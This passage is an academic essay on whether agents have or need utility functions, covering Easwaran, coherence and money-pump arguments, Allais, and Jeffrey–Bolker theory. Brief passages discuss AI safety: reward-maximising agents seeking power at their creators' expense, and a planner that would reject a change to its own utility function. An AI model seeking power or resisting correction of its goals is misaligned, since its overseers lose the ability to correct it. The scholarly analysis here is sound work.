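Easwaran proves that these steps yield every strict preference that expected utility theory does between acts on the same states, as long as the acts' utilities have upper and lower bounds. The proof assumes that utilities and probabilities are real numbers, and that any event with a positive probability can be divided into less probable ones. The principles also settle some cases that the ordinary formula cannot. For example, a game that gives 2ⁿ units of utility if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n has infinite expected utility. Adding a separate coin toss that gives 3 more units on heads and takes away 1 on tails leaves the expected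 utility infinite, so the formula doesn't rank the two games. But if we move 1.5 units from heads to tails, the extra toss adds 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, so the game with the extra toss is better.

Someone who cares about risk may reject the trade-off principle. If the engineer cares more about improving her worst outcome than her best, gaining 0.5 if she fails does not balance losing 0.5 if she succeeds. Easwaran suspects that a principle modified along the lines of Buchak's theory of risk could accommodate her.

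A more basic question is where the differences in utility come from. Measuring them with the standard gamble required assuming that the engineer ranks lotteries by expected utility, which Easwaran can't assume because he wants to derive it. He leaves open what in an agent's psychology determines the differences, and allows that the answer may lead back to a representation theorem. His proof helps someone who already believes that utilities are real quantities, but gives a behaviourist no reason to believe that they are.

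### The procedure written as a program

A programmer can set the differences for a machine by writing the numbers into the code. The following planner goes through a list of options, predicts the possible outcomes of each, scores each outcome, averages the scores and returns the option with the highest average.

```
choose(options):
    best_option = none
    best_total = minus infinity
    for each option in options:
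        total = 0
        for each (outcome, probability) in predict(option):
            total = total + probability × utility(outcome)
        if total > best_total:
            best_option = option
            best_total = total
    return best_option
```

Suppose the planner uses the engineer's utilities and evaluates staying first. `predict` returns the job with probability 1, so the total is 0.6 and staying becomes the best option so far. For joining, `predict` returns success and failure with probability 0.5 each. The total is 0.5, which is lower, so the planner returns staying after scoring three outcomes.

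This planner has a utility function in a stronger sense than a shopper whose purchases happen to fit one. If we change the job's utility to 0.4 and nothing else in the code, the planner joins. Their code shows which quantities each one computes, so we can also tell this planner apart from one that uses Zynda's rule.

When one choice leads to another, the number of evaluations this procedure requires grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each of d steps offers b options, and each option has a single predictable result, there are bᵈ complete courses of action, and the planner has to score the outcome of each. If the engineer had 10 options a month, a one-year plan would require 10¹² evaluations, which would take about 12 days at a million a second. A two-year plan would require 10²⁴, which would take about 32 billion years.

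Uncertainty adds to the computation. If each option has k possible results, the planner must score (b × k)ᵈ histories. It can start from the last step, average over the results of each option, keep the best option and work backwards. Even so, with two possible results per option, the one-year plan requires 20¹² evaluations, or about 130 years. If many histories lead to the same situation, the planner can save time by storing its results, but this helps only when the number of distinct situations is manageable.

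Real planners therefore approximate. They may drop options that look unpromising, sample some of the possible futures, or stop after a few steps and estimate how good the situation is. A chess program might score a position partly by counting pieces, although its goal is to win. The count helps estimate its chance of winning, and someone who mistook it for the program's utility function would wrongly predict that the program would never give up a queen to win the game.

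These shortcuts can also make the planner's choices inconsistent. If it searches further ahead for some sets of options than for others, it may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, like the engineer who is bad at arithmetic.

### AIXI with a general utility function

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has no such limits on computation. It considers a vast class of possible environments, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward, where rewards are numbers it receives from its environment. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the total reward with a utility function over entire histories of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists whenever this function is continuous. Part of their motivation was the concern that a reward-maximising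 agent would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

We learned very little about Shah's twitching robot from a utility function over histories, since some such function fits any behaviour. But AIXI's utility function determines what it does. AIXI would twitch if we gave it a function that scores histories by how much it twitches, with earlier twitches counting for more, and it would do something else if we gave it another function.

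Replacing rewards with a general utility function exposes a problem in AIXI. Some of its hypotheses predict the beginning of a history and then stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. The missing probability could be the chance that the interaction ends, which some researchers describe as the agent's death. The utility function would then have to score histories that end early.

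Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent repeatedly chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. If an ending only means no more reward, always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always choosing 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. If the utility function also gave a bonus of 1 to any history that ends, always choosing 2 would be the better policy, worth 5/3, because the interaction would be certain to end eventually.

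The missing probability could instead represent ignorance about how the history continues. Wyeth and Hutter then replace the ordinary average with a Choquet integral, which in this setting treats the missing probability as if it fell on the worst possible continuation. When utility is total reward, the integral gives AIXI's usual values. For other utility functions, the two interpretations can lead to different choices, and an agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance rather than a chance of ending may no longer maximise ordinary expected utility. So even an explicit utility function doesn't by itself determine how an agent should handle uncertainty.

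### The function an agent uses and the one it would endorse

A typing error might set the planner's utility for the job at 0.06 instead of 0.6. The planner would then choose the start-up, and the function with the error would still be its utility function. The programmer might want to correct the number, but the planner has no code that could reconsider it.

People can reconsider how much they value an outcome. Suppose the engineer assigns the job a utility of 0.6 when she makes her decision, but would settle on 0.4 after a month of talking to founders and former colleagues. An explanation of why she turned down the offer this morning has to use the function she decided with, which assigns 0.6. An adviser who wants to help her has reason to consider the function she would endorse on reflection, and might tell her to wait a month before deciding. If a friend says she is wrong about what she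 wants, he probably means that the two functions differ.

Thoma's account of preference falls between them. It allows the engineer to be mistaken about what her present reasons support, but it does not count reasons she would acquire only by talking to founders. If her present reasons support 0.6, she is right to stay on this account, even if she would later regret it.

An agent can also have one of these functions without the other. The planner computes with a function but doesn't endorse one. Someone who chooses jobs by habit may compute nothing but still have a clear view of how the outcomes compare once she thinks about it.

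Some agents would endorse whatever utility function they already use. Suppose the planner could change its utility for the job from 0.6 to 0.4. It would predict that the change would make it join. Its present function assigns 0.5 to joining and 0.6 to staying, so it would reject the change. The engineer can revise the 0.6 without judging the new number by the old one. For example, she might notice that she had forgotten how much she values choosing her own colleagues.

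Her answer may also depend on how she reflects. If she talks to the founders first, she might settle on 0.4, but if she first spends a week with someone whose start-up failed, she might settle on 0.7. More reflection might bring the two answers together, but it might not. If they remain different, she has no single utility function that she would endorse on reflection, even if she has a definite one that she uses today.

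## Whether a rational agent must have a utility function

Many decision theorists hold that rationality requires a single utility function, though many people would see nothing wrong if the engineer never settled on one value for her old job. The theorists' best-known argument is that anyone without such a function can end up giving away things she values for nothing.

### The coherence argument

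Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, put forward an argument of this kind in 2007 as a prediction about advanced AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks from such systems, developed it. In outline:

1. If an agent's choices do not fit the maximisation of expected utility, there are situations in which it will follow a *dominated strategy*. This is a strategy that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about, and better off in no way, than another strategy it could have followed.
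2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently capable agents will fit the maximisation of expected utility.

The conclusion is only that a utility function summarises such an agent's choices. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, therefore uses the argument to predict behaviour and takes no position on how the system works inside. Philosophers who want to show that expected utility is a standard for rational choice also need the first premise, but replace the second with a claim about what rational agents do.

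Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, illustrates the first premise with a trader called Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate is consistent with her trades, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3.

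Alice would have lost nothing by refusing every trade, and refusing wouldn't have revealed a rate of exchange. The example therefore shows that trading inconsistently leads to losses, but not that she needs a rate.

Yudkowsky describes examples like this one as illustrations, not proofs. As far as he understands it, the real argument is Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*. Among the policies an agent could follow, one dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

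Suppose the engineer could also work part-time at the start-up, which would be worth 0.7 to her if its product works and 0.2 if it doesn't. Staying is worth 0.6 either way, and joining is worth 1 if the product works and 0 if it doesn't. If she let a random draw decide, with a 0.25 chance of joining and a 0.75 chance of staying, she would expect 0.7 if the product works and 0.45 if it doesn't. The draw therefore dominates the part-time post, and, as the theorem implies, the post is not her best option at any probability of the product working. It is better than staying only if that probability is above 0.8, and better than joining only if it is below 0.4.

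The theorem gives a good reason to act as if one had probabilities. But it assumed the utilities 0.7 and 0.2 from the start, and someone who couldn't compare the part-time post with the other outcomes would have no such numbers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this objection in 2023 as part of a broader one, that none of the theorems people cite for the first premise states it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage identify which preferences fit expected utility but don't refer to dominated strategies. Wald's theorem does refer to them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

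The remaining arguments, called *money pumps*, describe series of trades that would leave an agent with something worse than it could have had. They rely on assumptions about how an agent should choose when it faces several decisions in a row, so they are not theorems about all agents.

### The pump against cycles

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to defend all four axioms in this way. His first example, set in 1955, is a candidate who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (A). She prefers A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because each step up in rank is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the difference in rank. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original contract and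 $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

If she knows which offers are coming, she can avoid this. Suppose only the last swap costs money. She can predict that she would pay to exchange B for A at the end, so accepting B in the second swap would leave her with A minus the payment. She prefers C to that, so she accepts C and stops.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. Let A⁻ be contract A minus a payment to the dean, which is small enough that she still prefers A⁻ to B. She starts with A, and the offers stop once she accepts one.

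1. The dean offers A⁻.
2. If she refuses, he offers B.
3. If she refuses again, he offers C. If she refuses that as well, she keeps A and pays nothing.

She reasons backwards from the last offer. At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. That makes the second offer a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A⁻ and B, and she takes A⁻. She has paid for a contract that she could have kept for free, even though she knew about every offer in advance.

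She might object that "A⁻ when I could have had A" is a different and worse outcome than plain A⁻. Sen's dinner guest example raises the same problem. Gustafsson responds by counting two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. Like Sen, he has to rely on a view about what it is reasonable to care about.

I find no gap in the reasoning from the cycle to the payment, given that view.

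But avoiding cycles is much less than having a utility function. Someone who ranks very few things has no cycles.

### Preferential gaps

The engineer's colleague has the same job and the same offer, and he can't rank them. Let A be keeping the job, B joining the start-up, and A⁻ keeping the job with $100 a year less pay. He prefers A to A⁻. If he were indifferent between A and B, he would prefer B to A⁻, but he has no preference between those two either. He has a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that persists when one of the options becomes slightly better or worse.

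Suppose a person prefers A to A⁻ but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give B the same number as both A and A⁻ while giving A a higher number than A⁻. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps in preference, so a defender of the coherence argument has to show that they lead to losses.

The philosopher Ruth Chang described the simplest attempt in 1997. The colleague can keep A or move on to a choice between B and A⁻. He doesn't prefer A to B, so he might move on. He doesn't prefer B to A⁻, so he might then take A⁻. If he does both, he ends up with A⁻ when he could have had A.

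The professor's preferences forced her to pay, whereas nothing forces the colleague to. Gustafsson concedes that this makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might only end up exchanging B for A. He instead uses the case to argue for a rule of caution. Taking both steps would be irrational, so at least one of them must be. It can't be the second, because by then A is gone and the colleague has no preference between the remaining options. So it must be the first, and Gustafsson argues that this step is irrational whatever the colleague would choose next, since the rationality of a choice shouldn't depend on what happens later. Under the rule, the colleague should not give up an option if he might then choose a worse version of it and has no chance of anything he prefers to that worse version.

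With this rule, Gustafsson can build a pump that does force a payment. Let A⁻⁻ be the job with $200 less pay and B⁻ the start-up with $100 less, and suppose that the colleague's gap remains despite these pay cuts. He starts with A and is offered A⁻, A⁻⁻, B and B⁻, in that order. As before, accepting any offer ends the sequence. If he refuses all four, he keeps A.

- At the fourth offer he has no preference between B⁻ and A, so he might take either.
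- At the third, refusing B might leave him with B⁻, and it can't lead to anything he prefers to B. Caution tells him to take B.
- At the second, he is therefore choosing between A⁻⁻ and B, and he might take either.
- At the first, refusing A⁻ might leave him with A⁻⁻, and it can't lead to anything he prefers to A⁻. Caution tells him to take A⁻.

So he gives up $100 to keep a job that he could have kept at full pay.

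Much of the case for expected utility depends on this pump, because several of Gustafsson's other arguments assume completeness:

| Requirement | Does his argument for it assume completeness? |
|---|---|
| No cycles | No |
| Completeness | No |
| Transitivity | Yes |
| Independence, weak form: mixing in a third thing never reverses a preference | No |
| Independence, full form: mixing in a third thing preserves a preference | Yes, and transitivity |
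| Continuity | Yes, and transitivity and full independence |

Transitivity shows why he needs it. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A. Gustafsson makes A slightly worse, so that she still prefers A⁻ to B. Since she was indifferent between C and A, she now prefers C to A⁻. This completes a cycle of preferences, and the dean can use it to make her pay. But if she has a gap between C and A instead of being indifferent, she may not prefer C to A⁻, so there may be no cycle.

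For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. The engineer who refuses any lottery with a chance of failure would pay the same fixed sum to remove a risk of one in ten or one in a billion. That looks extravagant, but she gets some reduction in risk for her money, even if it is tiny. Bales concludes that the first premise of the coherence argument is false, or at least unsupported, because nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a guaranteed loss. He suggests that we might treat continuity as a simplifying assumption or use a formal model that does without it.

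### A policy that avoids the pump

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps can follow a simple policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. In Chang's example, the colleague who gives up A will then refuse A⁻ and take B. He doesn't have to act against his preferences, because he never preferred A⁻ to B.

The policy also protects the colleague from Gustafsson's longer pump. If he refuses B at the third offer, he won't take B⁻ at the fourth, so he can refuse B without risk and end up with A. If he refuses A⁻ at the first offer, he won't take A⁻⁻ at the second. Whatever he does after refusing the first offer, he ends up with A or B at full pay.

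Thornley argues that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences, provided that the agent knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy excluded X because it is worse than Z, which the agent had turned down, and told him to take Y, although he prefers X to Y. Then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than Z. Every option ahead of him would have been worse than one he already had, so, reasoning backwards, he would never have turned that one down.

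Gustafsson considers a similar approach, on which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He agrees that this would block his argument if rationality required it, but he doubts that it does. The colleague might have planned to keep A because B⁻ was worse than B, but by the fourth offer B is no longer available, so that reason is gone. He holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, so past refusals are irrelevant.

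That principle is plausible when the agent has a preference between the remaining options, but it is harder to accept as a reason for paying. Suppose the colleague knows that he always takes the start-up when he has no preference. Moving on in Chang's example would then be a safe way to get B, yet it is still irrational under Gustafsson's rule of caution. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling, and his answer relies on the same principle about past choices. A critic can accept that taking A⁻ at the second step wouldn't be a mistake and still say that someone who is sure he won't take it needn't pay to avoid it.

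If the question is what an AI system will do, Thornley only has to show that a capable system has reason to follow the policy, not that departing from it would be irrational. The policy protects the system from this kind of loss without making it worse off by its own standards. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour, but he doesn't develop the point.

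Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that a trader could exploit the gaps in an agent's preferences. Whenever the agent has no preference between two goods, the trader could swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. An agent following Thornley's policy would refuse the swap that left it with something worse than it had turned down. Yudkowsky also said that a rock easily avoids dominated strategies because it has no preferences, and he asked for an example of something that can steer the future powerfully, can't be seen as maximising expected utility and still isn't dominated. Thornley answered that a rock fits a utility function that assigns everything the same value, and gave as his example an arbitrarily powerful agent with the colleague's preferences among A, A⁻ and B.

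Neither reply settles how many gaps a powerful agent would have. An agent with a single gap would behave almost exactly like a maximiser, but one with many gaps could behave quite differently, and Thornley's argument doesn't limit the number. Sami Petersen has worked out a more general defence, in which the agent compares whole plans. It shows that, in decision trees of any size, the agent never follows a course of action when another would predictably have been better by its own standards.

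### Several utility functions

Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, suggests that preferences can be incomplete because people may regard several utility functions as reasonable ways to decide. A set of utility functions is then a natural replacement for the single function, and the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility.

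For example, the engineer's two rounds of reflection give two utility functions. Both assign 1 to success and 0 to failure, but one assigns 0.4 to the job and the other 0.7. If the start-up has a 0.8 chance of success, joining has the higher expected utility on both functions, and if it has a 0.3 chance, staying does. At 0.5, joining is better on the first function and staying is better on the second, so she has no preference. This lack of preference is a gap because it remains after a small pay cut that lowers the job to 0.39 and 0.69.

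Her preferences are still transitive, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function ranks A above C. They also satisfy independence, because each function does. In this respect, using a set of utility functions departs only slightly from the standard theory.

We can also read the set as a committee whose members each have one utility function and a veto. The committee exchanges what it has for something else only if every member gains. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once used this model to argue that a system could be safe from exploitation without having a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reject that conclusion. Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who have to share a pizza:

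| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. Suppose they are equally likely to hold mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they keep what they have, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David on average.

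The agreement can fail if one kind of offer is more common. If John and David hold mushroom with probability 0.2 and anchovy with probability 0.8, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with probability 0.25, the chance of ending with anchovy stays at 0.8, and the 0.2 chance of mushroom becomes a 0.2 chance of pepperoni. John's average rises from 1.2 to 1.4 and David's from 2.6 to 2.8.

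Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this to any system that prefers A to B but has no preference between either of them and C. Such a system can gain by filling in its missing preferences in advance, perhaps at random. If a system has no such trio, a utility function already fits its preferences. They infer that only systems with a utility function are stable. They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. For example, the committee's members may expect different offers, and then there may be no such agreement that suits both. Oddly, the committee also looks ahead when it makes the agreement but not when it trades.

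That last weakness matters most for a single agent with gaps in its preferences. Such an agent can apply its utility functions to whole plans instead of rejecting every trade that lowers one of them. In the first pizza example, accepting both offers scores 0.5 higher than refusing both on each function, so the agent prefers to accept both and needs no contract to do so. It still has no preference between mushroom and anchovy if that is the only choice it faces.

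Wentworth and Lorell are right that an observer who saw only the trades such an agent makes while carrying out its plan would fit a utility function to them. The agent trades as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. The argument may also apply to systems that do trade one step at a time, if a designer or evolution shapes their preferences beforehand.

### Independence and the Allais choices

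A set of utility functions satisfies independence, but many people's choices seem not to. Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953. Imagine 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn, and four lotteries:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
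| 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose lottery 1 over lottery 2 because they would hate to miss a guaranteed million. They also choose lottery 4 over lottery 3 because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But lotteries 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do lotteries 3 and 4. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical.

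No utilities fit both choices. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). Preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 requires the opposite. Someone who maximises expected utility should choose lotteries 2 and 4 if the extra $4 million is worth more than a tenth as much to her as the first million, and lotteries 1 and 3 if it is worth less.

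Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows the common pattern. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If r is the weighting function and a lottery has outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, its value is

u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

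If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that she may not get. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2:

- Lottery 1: 1.
- Lottery 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- Lottery 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- Lottery 4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

Buchak's agent chooses lotteries 1 and 4. With the same utilities, expected utility theory gives lottery 2 a value of 1.09 and recommends lotteries 2 and 4. Buchak's agent therefore evaluates outcomes with a utility function but doesn't maximise expected utility.

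Yudkowsky argues that the Allais pattern leads to dominated strategies. In his version, a person pays a penny to swap one gamble for another before a coin toss, then pays a second penny to swap back if the toss goes her way. Someone who foresaw that she would swap back would not pay the first penny.

Gustafsson's money pump against violations of independence works even on people who look ahead, and it doesn't assume completeness. Suppose Buchak's agent holds lottery 1, which guarantees her $1 million. A dealer will draw a ticket, and if it is one of the first 11, he will tell her so and offer to exchange her million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She knows that she would accept, because she would value that chance at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million at 1. Her prospects before the draw are therefore those of lottery 2, which she values at 0.9901. If the dealer offers to cancel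 the later exchange for a small fee, she will pay it as long as it lowers her utility by less than 0.0099. She will then have paid to keep a million that she could have kept for free by refusing both offers.

Thornley's policy can't help her, because she strictly prefers the later exchange when it comes, and sticking to a plan to refuse it would mean acting against that preference. Violating independence is therefore worse than having gaps, since the colleague can avoid losses by using his memory, while she has to pay, bind herself, or act against her preference.

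Gustafsson cites Buchak among those who object that the better course isn't available at the start, since the agent can't make her later self refuse. On that view, the agent pays for protection against a later choice that she now regards as too risky, much as someone on a diet might pay to have the biscuits removed. Gustafsson replies that the better course is unavailable only because of the structure of the agent's own preferences. The reply is fair, since an expected-utility maximiser with fixed utilities would never need this protection. But it doesn't settle whether paying the occasional fee shows that she is irrational or is an acceptable consequence of caring about risk as she does.

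We could also try to defend expected utility by saying that people value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that such feelings have some value but doubts that a minute's comfort should determine a choice about millions of dollars.

Buchak's weighting doesn't cover every violation. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered a $100 prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests they think it is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, so reweighting probabilities doesn't remove the conflict. Gustafsson's arguments apply here as well.

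### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

The second premise of the coherence argument is that capable agents won't follow dominated strategies, which Bales also doubts. Company boards operate under strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences for the board even if each member's preferences are consistent. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting because these cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

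Bales thinks that the benefits of obeying the axioms are smaller than they look. A money pump is dangerous only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Even a perfect maximiser of expected utility can fall victim to fraud or threats. Making a system obey the axioms also takes effort that developers could put into making it better at finance, for example, which might protect it from larger losses. And in complicated situations, exact maximisation requires more computation than any real system can do.

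An agent with cyclic preferences may even have a reason to keep them. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. It could break the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, but the successor would then spend resources to exchange C for A, which the designer considers worse. Changing either of the other preferences would create the same problem. Bales still expects pressure to avoid exploitation to push advanced systems some way towards maximising expected utility, mainly in situations they often face and where others are likely to exploit them.

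## Expected utility defined on propositions instead of outcomes

The versions of expected utility theory described so far start from a list of outcomes that covers everything the agent cares about. Such a list is rarely available outside simplified examples like the engineer's. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how to calculate expected utility without completing the list. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind the theory, which is now named after both men.

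### Desirability

In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent's beliefs and preferences are about the same things, namely *propositions*, which are claims that can be true or false. "The start-up fails" is a proposition, and so is "I join the start-up". An option is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. Every proposition that she considers possible has a probability P and a *desirability* V, which measures how good its being true would be for her. If A and B can't both be true, then

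V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of "A or B" is an average of the two desirabilities, and the more probable proposition counts for more.

Since "I join" is a proposition, the engineer needs a probability for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she will join, and an even chance of success if she does. "I join and it succeeds" and "I join and it fails" then have a probability of 0.2 each, so

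V(I join) = (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5.

Staying has a desirability of 0.6, so she stays, as before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention that Isaac Levi thought it made no sense for people to assign probabilities to a choice they are still making, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that deliberation often needs such probabilities. In this calculation, the probability she assigns to joining makes no difference. If she thought there was a 0.8 chance that she would join, the two cases would have a probability of 0.4 each, and the desirability of joining would still be 0.5.

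Suppose we split success into two cases, one where she owns a share of the start-up (probability 0.05, desirability 1.6) and one where she just draws a salary (probability 0.15, desirability 0.8). The desirability of joining and succeeding is still (0.05 × 1.6 + 0.15 × 0.8) / 0.2 = 1. If we calculate the desirability of joining from these two cases and failure, we again get (0.08 + 0.12 + 0) / 0.4 = 0.5.

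The totals agree because her numbers were consistent. If she thought the share and the salary equally probable, the desirability of success would be 1.2, which conflicts with her original 1. She would then have to revise a probability or a desirability, and the averaging rule doesn't determine which.

### Why the theory needs no complete worlds

Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely she is to drown. Broome allows that a complete description of a possible world might be an outcome whose value depends on no further probabilities, but nobody making a decision has such a description in mind.

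Bolker's axioms do without complete worlds. They assume that every proposition the agent considers possible can be split into more specific ones, and we can always make this true by adding how some coin will land. No proposition therefore describes a world completely, and every proposition's desirability depends on probabilities. The engineer can give failure a desirability of 0 without first imagining how long she would be out of work, because the 0 is already an average over the possibilities.

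This also removes the strange acts that Savage's theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade. She likes lemonade more in hot weather, so the outcome has to include the weather, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage requires her to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one in which she drinks lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. Jeffrey requires her to rank only what she thinks could happen. He also lets probabilities depend on the agent's choice, so a smoker can think a long life more likely if she quits. Savage's theory needs states that are independent of that choice.

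Bolker's theorem shows that if preferences over propositions are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy two further axioms, there are probabilities and desirabilities that fit them. The first of these axioms, *averaging*, is that "A or B" ranks between A and B if one is better than the other, and equal to both if they are equally good. Broome points out that this is much weaker than independence, because it only covers mixtures of A and B weighted by the agent's own probabilities. It also doesn't directly exclude the common choices in Allais's example. "I win nothing after turning down a sure million" can be less desirable than "I win nothing", and the agent doesn't have to rank absurd acts that produce the first when nobody offered her a sure million. As with Sen's dinner guest, the theorist still has to decide which differences of this kind to allow.

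The second axiom, *impartiality*, is harder to justify. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better than both and incompatible with both. If the agent ranks "A or C" and "B or C" equally, she must think A and B equally probable, because a less probable A would give C more weight in the average. The axiom requires this test to give the same result whichever C we use. But this explanation assumes that she weights the alternatives by their probabilities, which the theorem was supposed to establish. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it." Broome replies that one of Savage's axioms is in the same position.

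### Why the numbers are less unique

Preferences fix the probabilities and desirabilities less tightly than they fix von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. If every desirability V in the engineer's example is above −1, we can multiply each probability by 1 + V and rescale the results so that the probabilities of all the possibilities again add up to 1. We then replace each desirability V with 2V/(1 + V), which keeps the desirability of success at 1. The new numbers obey the same averaging rule and fit the same preferences.

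| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success if she joins | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Desirability of success | 1 | 1 |
| Desirability of failure | 0 | 0 |
| Desirability of staying | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Desirability of joining | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Both engineers stay. The first thinks joining is equally likely to end in success or failure, and the second thinks success is twice as likely as failure. The second engineer's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, unlike those of Zynda's alternative engineer.

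When she ranks the job equal to a ticket with a stated 0.6 chance of success, the standard gamble gives the job a desirability of 0.6 only if she believes the stated chance. In the second description, she treats the ticket as having a 0.75 chance, so the same ranking gives the job a desirability of 0.75.

In general, Bolker's theorem allows us to replace V by (aV + b)/(cV + d), with some conditions on the constants, if we adjust the probabilities to match. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allow only aV + b, with a positive. The two theories allow the same replacements when desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because cV + d must stay positive, which is then possible only if c is 0.

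Demski, an AI safety researcher, gives a stranger case in *probability is real and value is complex*. A traveller thinks two states of the land are equally probable, whichever path he takes. In one, the left path leads to a rich city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). He goes left, which is worth 0.25 on average, rather than right, which is worth −0.25. The same preferences can also be represented with different probabilities and utilities, under which he thinks that if he goes left, there is only about a 0.25 chance that the city is there. So his preferences don't determine whether he regards his choice as evidence about the land.

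According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this looseness may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory, since they want to infer beliefs from preferences. Joyce thinks the looseness is correct, because preferences alone shouldn't reveal exactly what someone believes. For those who want unique numbers, he suggests adding axioms about which propositions the agent thinks more probable. Richard Bradley gets unique numbers by adding conditional propositions such as "if I join, it will succeed".

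### Good news and good choices

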